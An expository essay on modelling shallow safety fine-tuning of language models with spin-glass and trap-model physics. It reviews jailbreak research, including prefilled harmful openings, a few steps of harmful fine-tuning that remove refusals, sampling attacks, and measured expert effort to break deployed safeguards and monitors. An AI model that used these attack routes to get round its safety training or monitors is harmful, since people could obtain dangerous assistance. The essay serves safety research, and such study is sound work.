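# What disordered-systems physics can and cannot explain about shallow safety training

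## Safety fine-tuning and the physics of disorder: the concepts needed

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model after pretraining to refuse harmful requests. Its effect is often shallow, mainly changing the first few words of a response, and a little further training can undo it. Several research groups have modelled this brittleness with the physics of disordered systems, the branch of statistical physics that studies window glass and magnets with random interactions between their atoms. Terms such as energy, barrier, trap and ageing have exact meanings in this field. Readers need to know them to tell whether a model of refusals applies the physics or only borrows its terms.

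### How a language model writes, and what training changes

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, called the context, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, giving a token with logit z a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the sampling temperature. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. A response of two hundred tokens therefore takes two hundred draws, each from a distribution that depends on the earlier draws. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

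Training sets the weights, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) that the model uses to compute its logits. Pretraining adjusts them so that the model gives high probability to the token that comes next in an enormous collection of text. The resulting base model continues a harmful question roughly as such text would. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same objective on different data. People write or select good responses to prompts, including refusals, and training raises the probability of those responses token by token.

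Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works instead on responses that the model itself generates. Human raters compare pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences as a score, and training shifts probability towards responses with high scores. Since a model can drift into odd text that happens to score well, developers subtract a penalty, and training maximises

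average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model).

The reference model is the model before this stage, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL measures how much two distributions differ. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses neither the reward model nor the sampling. It trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, raising the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's, relative to the same ratio in the reference model. β again limits how far the new model moves.

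*Escaping Alignment* (Marco Biroli, 2026), one of the physical models of repeated attacks on safety-trained models, summarizes safety training as an increase in the log-odds of safe completions over unsafe ones. For example, suppose only two openings matter for a harmful question, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.98 and 0.02. The log-odds of refusing is the natural logarithm of the refusal probability divided by the answer probability. Fine-tuning raises it from ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39 to ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89, an increase of 5.28.

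KL divergence measures how far one distribution P is from another, Q. It is the sum of ln(P/Q) over all outcomes, with each term weighted by P. For the fine-tuned model against the base model, that gives 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.20) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.80) = 1.48. The order matters, and putting the base model first gives 2.63. Suppose that at the twentieth token, fine-tuning changes the probabilities of two possible continuations only from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.62 and 0.38. The KL divergence there is 0.0008, well over a thousand times smaller. The divergence between whole responses is the sum of these per-token terms, averaged over responses, so we can measure how much of the change occurs at each position. In shallow safety alignment, nearly all of it occurs in the first few tokens, and measurements on chat models confirm this pattern.

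### A particle in two valleys

To reason about rare changes, physicists picture a small particle in a landscape with two valleys and a pass between them. Height represents energy. Friction is so strong that the particle would only slide downhill if it weren't for random kicks from its surroundings. Temperature measures the strength of these kicks. In models of refusals, the left valley will usually represent refusing and the right one answering, though the physics does not depend on the labels.

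Over a long enough time, the chance of finding the particle at a given point becomes proportional to exp(−energy/T), which is called the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. If the valleys are equally wide, with the bottom of the left one at energy 0 and the bottom of the right one at 1, the particle spends e ≈ 2.7 times as long on the left as on the right at T = 1, and about 7.4 times as long at T = 0.5. Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that the softmax has the same form, with tokens as states, negative logits as energies, and the sampling temperature as T. In the example above, the fine-tuned model's odds of the refusing opening are 49 to 1 at T = 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, to 2,401 to 1, and doubling it reduces them to 7 to 1.

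How long the particle takes to get from one valley to the other is a separate matter. Let the pass stand at energy 5. The Arrhenius law, which came out of the study of chemical reactions, gives the average time to cross as

time ≈ C × exp(barrier/T),

where the barrier is the height of the pass above the valley floor. The rate of escape is one over this time, so it is proportional to exp(−barrier/T). From the left the barrier is 5 and the time about 148 C. From the right it is 4 and the time about 55 C. At half the temperature the wait on the left grows to some 22,000 C. The factor C depends on the shape of the ground. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, a review of the mathematics, gives the formula for it, in which a broader pass shortens the wait, and notes that a full proof for landscapes of more than one dimension came only in 2004.

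Berglund's sketch of why the law holds is useful here because the same structure recurs with language models. Berglund divides time into equal intervals. In each interval, the particle has a small probability p, close to exp(−barrier/T), of crossing the pass. If it fails, it falls back to the valley floor and starts afresh. The number of intervals it needs is then like the number of throws of a loaded die until the first six. The average is 1/p, and the probability that the particle is still in the valley falls exponentially with time. A valley that holds the particle for a very long time but is not its final resting state is called a *metastable state*.

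If the pass rises from 5 to 10 and both valleys stay the same, the waiting times grow by a factor of 148, but the long-run share of time in each valley does not change. Equilibrium probabilities depend on the depths of the valleys, not on the barrier between them. One can always convert a language model's output probabilities into energies, but a barrier is a property of a process that moves from state to state, so anyone who claims that a barrier exists has to name the process.

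### Disorder that stays put

The random kicks are thermal disorder, which changes from moment to moment. Quenched disorder is randomness in the landscape. It is fixed for any one system but differs between systems. For example, each two-valley landscape could have a pass whose height is chosen at random and then stays the same. *Metastates and Replica Symmetry Breaking* (2022) notes that statistical mechanics was developed around thermal disorder, and that quenched disorder poses particular difficulties for it.

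Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose half the landscapes have low passes, with a 0.1 chance of escape per attempt, and half have high passes, with a 0.001 chance. After 100 attempts, almost no particles remain behind low passes, but about 90 per cent remain behind high ones, so about 45 per cent remain overall. If every landscape had the average chance of 0.0505, only 0.6 per cent would remain. Escape also appears to slow down with time, although no landscape has changed, because the particles behind low passes leave first. This argument needs no physics beyond repeated attempts, so it also applies to patients, light bulbs or prompts.

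Spin glasses are the classic case of quenched disorder. A spin glass can be modelled as many tiny magnets, or spins, each of which can point up or down. Some pairs have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways, in a random pattern that never changes. If three spins form a triangle with an odd number of "opposite" pairs, no arrangement gives all three pairs their lower energy. Physicists call this frustration. A large system of this kind can have an enormous number of valleys, or metastable states, instead of two. *Role of the Finite Replica Analysis in the Mean-Field Theory* (2015) links the extremely slow dynamics of spin glasses to the structure of these states.

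To describe such a landscape, theorists compare replicas, copies with the same fixed preferences but independent thermal noise, and ask how similar the copies end up. Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson introduced the method for spin glasses. David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick then applied it to a model in which every spin interacts with every other, but their solution was unstable at low temperature. In 1979 Giorgio Parisi found the correct solution, in which the copies settle into different valleys and the valleys form a hierarchy of groups within groups. This is called *replica symmetry breaking*. Physicists dispute how far it extends beyond models where everything interacts with everything. Newman and Stein, in *Ordering and Broken Symmetry in Short-Ranged Spin Glasses*, conclude that no form of it can describe spin glasses with short-range interactions in any finite dimension. Anyone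 who applies the idea to language models is therefore borrowing one that is settled for magnets in which all spins interact but contested for magnets with short-range interactions.

### Random energies, traps and ageing

Later work on refusals takes most of what it borrows from two simplified models in this tradition. The first is the random-energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced in 1980. It leaves out the individual interactions and gives each arrangement of the spins its own energy, drawn independently from a bell curve, as described in *Rigorous results on some simple spin glass models*. Even twenty spins have about a million arrangements. At low temperature only the lowest energies matter, and these follow a general law for the extreme values of large random samples. Near the bottom, the number of states falls exponentially as the energy decreases.

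Jean-Philippe Bouchaud's trap model of 1992 starts from that exponential. It replaces the two valleys with many traps of random depth. The probability that a given trap is deeper than E is exp(−E/T_g), where T_g is the glass temperature. By the Arrhenius law, the particle escapes a trap of depth E after a time of about exp(E/T), in suitable units, and then lands in another trap at random. A trap holds the particle for longer than a time t if its depth exceeds T ln t, which has probability exp(−T ln t/T_g), or t to the power −T/T_g. The exponential distribution of depths therefore produces a power-law distribution of holding times. At half the glass temperature, one trap in ten holds the particle for more than 100 units of time and one in a hundred for more than 10,000. Below T_g the average holding time is infinite, so the system never reaches equilibrium.

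Marco Biroli cites both Derrida and Bouchaud in postulating exponentially distributed barriers for language models. *Numerical evidences of universal trap-like aging dynamics* (2017) lists two simplifications in Bouchaud's trap model: the energies of neighbouring traps are unrelated, and the particle can reach any trap in a single jump. The distribution of trap depths is also an input to the model. *Universal activated aging and weak ergodicity breaking in spin and structural glasses* (2025) calls it the key input, from which the rest of the dynamics follows. In magnets, an argument about the extremes of very many energies supports the exponential form. For prompts or responses, somebody would have to make that argument again or measure the distribution.

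Ageing is the most distinctive behaviour of glasses, materials that get stuck as they cool, before they can reach an orderly arrangement. *A Crash Course on Aging*, by Giulio Biroli, gives the example of a silver alloy with 2.6 per cent manganese. Experimenters cool it in a weak magnetic field to 9 kelvin, just below its glass temperature, wait, and then switch off the field. The longer they wait, the more slowly the magnetisation decays. The trap model reproduces this because a particle that has wandered for a time t has probably spent most of it in one trap whose holding time is comparable to t.

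Ageing is nonetheless weak evidence for traps. The same lectures cover an ordinary ferromagnet, which has no quenched disorder but also ages after sudden cooling because its magnetic domains keep growing. In the solvable spin-glass models, the particle slows because the ground gets flatter and offers fewer ways down as it descends, and it need not hop over any barrier. The factory of two-valley landscapes is even further from ageing, because although the population slows down, a particle that has waited a long time behind its pass is exactly as likely to escape as it was at the start.

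### What would count as an explanation

A statement such as "refusals sit behind a barrier" can mean at least four things, and they call for different evidence.

A link between physics and a language model may be a mathematical identity. For example, the softmax is a Gibbs distribution by algebra, whatever the logits are, so the identity holds equally for a model that refuses robustly and for one that complies at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, relations of mathematical necessity are not mechanisms because they do not depend on how this particular world works.

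It may be an analogy. The philosopher Mary Hesse called an analogy formal when two systems obey the same equation, as a pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit do (*Models in Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). She also sorted the features of the two systems into those they share, those they do not, and those nobody has checked yet. Text generation shares the Gibbs form, which its token probabilities follow. But the particle can come back to where it was, while a context only grows, so the process never returns to an earlier state, as Farid notes. The unchecked features make an analogy useful in research because each one suggests an experiment, though the experiment still has to be run.

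A fitted effective model goes further, reproducing behaviour with a few adjustable numbers while leaving open what they correspond to inside the system. Farid gives a good example from outside safety, the loops in which small language models keep repeating a phrase. The barrier to leaving a loop is the gap in logits between the repeated token and its best competitor, which grows with each repetition before levelling off. Farid used three numbers per loop, measured in a single run that always takes the most probable token, and one fitted constant per language model. These gave the temperature at which half the loops break up, with a median error between 9 and 25 per cent. Even in this favourable case, the sampler leaves the loop in one jump rather than climbing the barrier gradually.

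A mechanism also requires that the model's variables correspond to parts or activities of the real system, and that the dependencies between them correspond to real causal relations. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, illustrate the difference with the gas law. The law explains why a balloon swelled when somebody heated it, because heating is a cause one can manipulate, but explaining why gases obey the law requires an account of their molecules. Likewise, a barrier in a language model would be part of a mechanism if researchers could find it in the activations (the numbers the network computes on its way to the logits), raise or lower it, and see refusals change as predicted.

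A physical explanation, as opposed to a description in physical language, must among other things use quantities that can be measured independently of the fit. If a barrier height comes only from a curve fitted to attack results, calling the barrier high only restates that attacks seldom worked. Researchers who study real glasses may be unable to meet this requirement because they cannot see the landscape. Those who study neural networks should meet it because they can record every weight, activation and gradient, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

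The explanation must also predict results it was not fitted to. Philosophers have argued over this requirement since the nineteenth century, when William Whewell gave special weight to successful predictions and John Stuart Mill thought them fit to impress the ignorant. John Worrall's version is useful here. According to *Introduction Novel Predictions*, by Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz, he holds that real confirmation requires data independent of those used to fix the free parameters. Colin Howson objected with the example of an urn of black and white tickets, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). The share of black tickets in many draws strongly supports an estimate of the share in the urn, even though the estimate comes from those same draws. Howson is right about the urn, but his example works because everyone already accepts the model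 of independent draws and only one number is missing. With refusals, the explanatory model itself is in question, so it must still be tested on independent data.

Lastly, the explanation must do better than a simpler model without physics. Alan Musgrave proposed that a prediction counts as novel when the best rival theory does not also make it. In the rival model here, attempts are independent and prompts differ in their unsafe rate, the probability that a single attempt yields an unsafe response. As with the landscapes with high and low passes, these differences are enough to make escape seem to slow down over time, so a slowly flattening curve of attack results is not evidence for barriers over the simpler model. The two accounts predict different results only where the physics makes an additional claim, for instance about how a change of temperature affects each prompt.

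## How brittle safety fine-tuning is, as measured

Any explanation of refusals has to account for a small set of measurements, most of which first appeared in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduced the idea of shallow safety alignment. It received an Outstanding Paper Award for this idea at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, according to Princeton Engineering's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*.

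Qi and colleagues tested two open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, each available as a base model and as a chat model with safety fine-tuning. Their test set, HEx-PHI, has 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of every response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so their percentages leave out milder failures.

### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to obtain harmful answers to the 330 instructions, then ran each chat model and its base model on those answers. At each token, they computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

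The chat models' refusals nearly always start the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1 per cent of the instructions. Qi and colleagues tested the effect of these openings alone by supplying them to the base models, which then generated the rest of the response. Without an opening, base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions. The figure fell to 14.4 per cent after "I apologize" and to 2.1 per cent after "I apologize, but I cannot". With the longer phrase, base Gemma's figure fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. So a base model can already continue a refusal when given the opening. Fine-tuning could therefore get nearly all of its measured effect just by making the opening likely, and the KL curves suggest that this is largely how it works.

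The chat model also often continues a harmful answer that has been started for it. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of one, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it harmfully in 42.1 per cent of cases, up from almost none. The rate was 51.5 per cent with ten tokens, 56.1 per cent with twenty and 57.0 per cent with forty.

That curve flattens well short of 100 per cent, and the averages do not show why. Every prompt could have an unsafe rate of 0.57 after forty tokens, or 57 per cent of prompts could always fail and the rest never. This matters for the physics because quenched disorder is a claim about how prompts differ. If all 330 prompts had the same unsafe rate of 0.57, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points between runs. Over three runs, Qi and colleagues report a spread of 0.4 points at forty tokens and between 0.9 and 2.5 at the shorter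 lengths. For the base model without a supplied opening, they report 0.8, compared with the 2.6 or so expected if all prompts had the same rate. Spreads this small suggest that prompts differ a good deal, although three runs are too few to say by how much.

### Six gradient steps

An attacker who can train the model can get harmful answers without supplying the start of each answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions paired with harmful answers, using 64 examples per gradient step. Before this fine-tuning, 1.5 per cent of the model's answers on the HEx-PHI benchmark were harmful. The figure rose to 22.4 per cent after two steps, 76.4 per cent after four, and 87.9 per cent after six, which is fewer than four passes through the 100 examples. The gradients were largest and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens of the answer, where the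 original chat model gives harmful answers the least probability.

The log-odds of a harmful answer rose by 2.9 over the first two steps, 2.4 over the next two and 0.8 over the last two. A fairly steady rise in log-odds produces an S-shaped curve of percentages like this one, so the leap between the second and fourth steps, though it looks sudden, is not by itself evidence of a barrier. The figures are averages over prompts, however, and could hide abrupt changes in individual ones.

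Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens safety, though less than harmful data does. Ten steps of training on Samsum, a summarising dataset, raised the share of harmful responses from 1.5 to 22.1 per cent, and ten steps on a set of database queries raised it to 13.6 per cent. After more than 600 steps, the figures were only 25.5 and 14.9 per cent, so most of the increase came in the first ten steps. Qi and colleagues hypothesise that the cause is a mismatch in how responses begin. On ordinary requests, the chat model is highly confident of a few friendly stock openings, whereas the task data go straight to the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients at the first tokens, which may also overwrite the refusals that begin at the same positions.

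### Changing the depth, protecting the start

None of this yet shows that shallowness causes the brittleness. Qi and colleagues tested that with two interventions.

In the first experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. The training data included 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the training response was an ordinary refusal. The other half, it began with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched to the refusal. Harmless instructions, paired with the original model's own answers, were included to preserve its other behaviour. Training greatly increased the divergence from the base model at later tokens, as intended. With five harmful tokens supplied, harmful completions fell from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent, and with forty, from 57.0 to 4.5 per cent. The model lost little usefulness,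 winning 49.5 per cent of comparisons with a reference model, against 51.8 per cent before.

Those gains are unsurprising, since the model had been trained on almost the same situation. Two attacks that were not in its training are better evidence. One adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, and its success rate on HEx-PHI fell from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent. The other samples dozens of responses to each prompt at varied settings and keeps the most harmful. Its success rate fell from 54.9 to 11.3 per cent on HEx-PHI and from 84.3 to 1.0 per cent on a second test set. Deeper safety training therefore seems to help against attacks on a finished model. However, some of the improvement may come from training on extra refusals, because the comparison model had no additional training.

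The second intervention leaves the chat model alone and changes how others may fine-tune it. It multiplies the ordinary gradient at each token by a weight,

w = 2 / (1 + exp(β × ln(p_new/p_chat))),

where p_new and p_chat are the probabilities that the model in training and the original chat model give to the training token. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has made a token ten times as likely as before, it keeps 2 per cent of its normal gradient if it is among the second to fifth, and 89 per cent if it comes later.

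With this constraint, training on the 100 harmful examples ended at 4.6 per cent harmful answers instead of 88.9. With the weak setting of 0.1 at every position, it ended at 86.2. These two constrained runs differ only in how tightly they hold the first five tokens, so comparing them gives the paper's clearest causal evidence that this kind of fine-tuning does its damage mainly through those tokens. Holding every token tightly reduced harmful answers further, to 0.5 per cent, but the model then learned harmless tasks less well. It scored 92.6 on the database queries, against 99.1 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 42.5 on the summaries, against 51.7. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, it solved only 2.1 per cent, against 41.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 25.5 before any. The safety test lets the model write its answer from the beginning, so it would not detect harmful habits that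 the constrained model picked up at later tokens.

The headline comparison also mixes the effect of the constraint with that of warm-up, because only the constrained runs raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Qi and colleagues separate the two effects in an appendix. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat, and its last column shows the model with recovery training.

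| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Ordinary, warm-up | Constraint only | Constraint, warm-up | Recovery-trained model, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 | 55.2 |
| Examples of absolute obedience | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 | 53.9 |
| Summaries (Samsum) | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Mathematics (GSM8k) | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

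For the harmful examples, warm-up alone has no effect, and the constraint provides most of the protection. For the summaries, warm-up alone removes nearly all of the damage, while the constraint alone leaves it at 23.1 per cent. The loss of safety under harmless training thus depends heavily on the size of the first few steps. The Gemma results support this. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, and harmless data left it at between 2.0 and 2.9 per cent, barely above its starting 1.8, though harmful examples still took it to 81.6.

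The last column shows that shallowness cannot fully explain the brittleness. Recovery training almost eliminated the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data, but after fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model's safety training still failed more than half the time. Making the safety training deeper slowed this loss of safety but did not prevent it.

Fine-tuning can undo even safety training that starts in pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted short safety verdicts throughout the pretraining text of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so that it learned to judge its own output as it wrote. After harmful fine-tuning, attacks succeeded on 7 per cent of prompts, against more than 75 per cent for a conventionally trained model. But this result depended on the model's provider mixing a few of the original safety examples into the new data and adding to each prompt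 a token that triggers a verdict. Anyone who can download the weights can skip both precautions. Without them, the attack success rate rose from 7 to 79.5 per cent after harmful fine-tuning, and from 0 to 20.75 per cent after harmless mathematics training.

### Per-token measurements since 2024

Later work has reproduced the early peak but complicated its interpretation. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the KL divergence between the chat and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B on HEx-PHI was about 1.8 at early tokens and fell to about 0.5. Attacks that supplied four tokens succeeded 47.5 per cent of the time.

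A late KL value of 0.5 is not negligible, but KL measures every change in a model's predictions, and much of this one may have little to do with safety. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model favours more than the chat model does are mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. *EOPSA* (2026), which describes a safety training method in which a model learns from a safer copy of itself, gives a rough breakdown. Where the two copies diverge, safety-critical tokens make up 29.0 per cent of the candidates and account for 48.3 per cent of the KL divergence. The rest of the divergence, just over half, comes from function words and other matters of style.

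Bach and colleagues also pushed the chat model away from its base model during generation. At every token, they lowered the logits of words that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. Attack success with four supplied tokens dropped from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent, so distance from the base model at later positions seems to protect against the attack. But the divergence needed ran from 10 down to 6, several times what the model's own training had produced at any position.

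In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with the same model given an instruction to behave safely, using responses to 500 harmful prompts. The divergence between the two spiked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after the 30th. Both sides of the comparison have the same weights, so fine-tuning cannot have caused the early peak. It must come from the point at which a response turns towards refusing or answering. Some of the concentration that Qi and colleagues observed could have the same origin.

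*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) identifies the tokens whose probabilities differ most between a chat model and its base model, regardless of their position, and proposes constraining them during fine-tuning. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the concentration of changes in early tokens to the base model's existing ability to continue a refusal, which leaves training little to change at later tokens. It also shows that a short harmful passage placed well inside a refusal can turn the rest of the response harmful, so the weak point can lie anywhere in a response.

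Ma, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) found the most informative exception to the early peak. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, they trained two chat models of about 8 billion parameters to write a brief assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, then a reply. The training rewarded the correct decision at the end of a long conversation. Their KL curve compares the models before and after this training, under the same instructions. The divergence spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades.

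This comparison differs from that of Qi and colleagues because it starts from a chat model that already had safety fine-tuning. The text used for the curve is also poorly suited to the comparison, because Ma and colleagues ran both versions on the reply that the chat model gives without the new instructions, which contains no assessment and no decision. The peak coincides only approximately with where the decision usually falls in the trained model's own responses.

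Their direct tests are stronger evidence. For 104 harmful requests, they supplied the decision to refuse or comply and let the model write the reply. When the decision was to refuse, even the untrained versions were safe every time, much as in the tests where Qi and colleagues gave refusal phrases to base models. When the decision was to comply, the untrained versions' safety collapsed, but the trained versions stayed far safer. So the decision steers the reply, but training also changed what the model writes after the decision, even though the KL curve falls there. Low divergence on one text evidently does not guarantee similar behaviour on another, and this applies to the original KL curves too.

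Protection after the decision was limited. When the experimenters forced a refusal and then supplied the start of a harmful answer, the trained Llama weakened gradually, while the trained Qwen became about as vulnerable as its untrained version once they had supplied enough of that answer's tokens. With the reward for correct decisions, Llama's average safety score in long conversations rose from 59.9 to 90.4 per cent, but its refusal rate for harmless questions on one test also rose, from 10.0 to 20.4 per cent.

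### Open models and deployed systems

Most of the data in this field come from open models with roughly 2 to 70 billion parameters, and the per-token studies above used models with 8 billion or fewer. Exceptions include the reasoning models of up to 671 billion parameters that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained in *SAVeR²* to assess the safety of a request before answering. But a per-token comparison needs a model's full output probabilities with and without safety fine-tuning, and companies do not publish these for their leading closed models. For those models, the available measure is how much effort an expert needs to defeat the safeguards.

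The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI systems' safeguards by trying to break them. When it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested, though some took much more effort than others. For two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one's safeguards against biological misuse and over 7 hours to defeat the other's. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well.

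AISI attributes the progress to several layers of defence. These include safety training that changes the model itself, such as OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, and separate systems that monitor conversations, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Companies also find and fix jailbreaks faster. More capable models were hardly more robust, with capability accounting for about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness across the models in one public competition.

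Protection also varies within a single system. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, probably because some monitors cover only one category. With open-weight models, an attacker can switch off the monitors and easily remove the trained refusals, and AISI's attacks on these models took very little time.

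In July 2026, companies still differed widely in how well their models resisted misuse. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to assist for under $300.

All of these results are for whole systems, so by themselves they do not show how deep the model's own refusals are. Suppose a model has an unsafe rate of 0.05 on some prompt, so that an attacker has an even chance of success after about 14 attempts. Adding a filter that independently misses one harmful answer in fifty lowers the combined rate to 0.001. An even chance now takes about 690 attempts, although the model's weights have not changed. A system that resists attacks for hours may therefore contain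 a model whose refusals are as shallow as Llama-2's, or much deeper. Theories of safety fine-tuning should be tested against measurements of the model itself.

### The facts to explain

1. **Concentration in early tokens.** Safety fine-tuning changes the output distribution most over the first few tokens. A theory should also allow for an early peak between two copies of a model with the same weights, and for a later one when training adds an explicit decision.

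2. **Loss under few training steps.** Six gradient steps on harmful examples can remove most refusals. Holding the first five tokens in place largely prevents this, while recovery training only reduces it.

3. **Loss under benign training.** Harmless data sometimes weaken refusals, mostly within the first ten steps. The effect is smaller than with harmful data, and in Llama-2 a gradual increase in the learning rate removes most of it.

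4. **Growth of success with repeated attempts.** A model that almost always refuses at its default settings can still give a harmful answer to more than half of the prompts when an attacker samples dozens of responses at varied settings. How success scales with the number of attempts is the main evidence for the spin-glass and trap models.

5. **Variation between prompts.** Some harmful requests fail far more readily than others in the same model. A theory has to predict the distribution of unsafe rates across prompts as well as their average.

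## Writing a model's outputs as an energy landscape

Take the responses a model could give to a prompt, with probabilities p(y), and assign each one the energy

E(y) = −ln p(y).

Since exp(−E(y)) then equals p(y), the probabilities form a Gibbs distribution at T = 1. At any other temperature T, multiplying the energies by T gives the same distribution. In the earlier example, fine-tuning lowered the probability of the answering opening from 0.80 to 0.02, which is equivalent to raising its energy from 0.22 to 3.91.

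The probabilities of a fair die can be written as energies, just as a language model's can. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) applies the same rewriting to classifiers, image generators, word embeddings and planning algorithms. Like the softmax identity, this rewriting cannot by itself explain why one model's refusals are brittle.

Energies alone do not determine barriers either, because barriers also depend on which responses count as neighbours, meaning which ones the process can reach in one step. Suppose a model gives a refusal with probability 0.90, a harmful answer with probability 0.0999, and a garbled text, half refusal and half answer, with probability 0.0001. The energies are 0.1, 2.3 and 9.2. A process that changes half the text at a time has to pass through the garbled text, so the barrier from refusal to answer is 9.1. A process that rewrites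 the whole text at every step can go directly from refusal to answer.

### What the rewriting is good for

The energy form is still useful for calculation. An energy scores a whole response, whereas a language model scores one token at a time. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves that each description can be converted exactly into the other. A token's logit equals the token's own contribution to the score plus the logarithm of the total weight, exp(−energy), of everything that could follow it. A model that predicts only the next token can therefore, in principle, take the rest of the response into account.

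Converting logits to energies takes far less computation than the reverse. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 200 tokens, computing energies from logits takes about ten million operations per response, while computing logits from energies requires summing over some 10^940 responses. Blondel and colleagues confirmed the equivalence on tiny models, where the sums are feasible, and caution that a real network may fail to learn the look-ahead term.

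Energies obtained this way need not have a simple structure. Dai and Du point out that even if the text came from a simple energy function, a next-token model would learn only complicated sums over it, and one generally could not recover the original function from those sums. This matters for physical models of refusals such as the one in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026), which uses a spin-glass energy with random interactions between tokens. Those interactions do not follow from the identity. Halder et al. call their energy-based sampler "one possible abstraction" and chose its form to keep the mathematics tractable.

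Adding two energies multiplies the corresponding distributions, so developers can combine separately trained requirements without training a new model. The energy view also suggests training methods. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) trains a model so that the statistics of its own text match those of good text, and reports the same accuracy as reinforcement learning without needing a reward. The most useful calculation for refusals is the optimum of preference training.

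### The optimum of preference training

For one prompt, the RLHF objective is, in symbols,

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/p_ref(y)),

where π is the model in training, r the reward and p_ref the reference model. Define a new distribution,

p\*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β ln Z + β ln(p\*(y)/p_ref(y)). Substituting it into J makes p_ref cancel, leaving

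J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ p\*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals p\* and positive otherwise, so p\* is the only optimum. Tan and Hong (2025) stress in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that this follows from the objective itself, regardless of the algorithm used to optimize it.

The energy of a response is now −ln p_ref(y) − r(y)/β. Unlike the bare identity, this formula could be false. The reference model and the reward model exist separately, so one can check whether training shifted each response's log-probability by r(y)/β, up to a constant.

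β acts as a temperature for the reward alone. When it is large, the optimum stays close to the reference model, and no value of β can give probability to a response that the reference model rules out completely, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Nor does a finite reward ever rule a response out. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, assumed that harmful responses remain possible after safety training and proved from this and other assumptions that jailbreaks are unpreventable. At this optimum, the assumption about harmful responses holds automatically, but it says little about how often they occur. A reward gap of 30β divides the odds of a harmful response by ten trillion.

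### After a harmful opening

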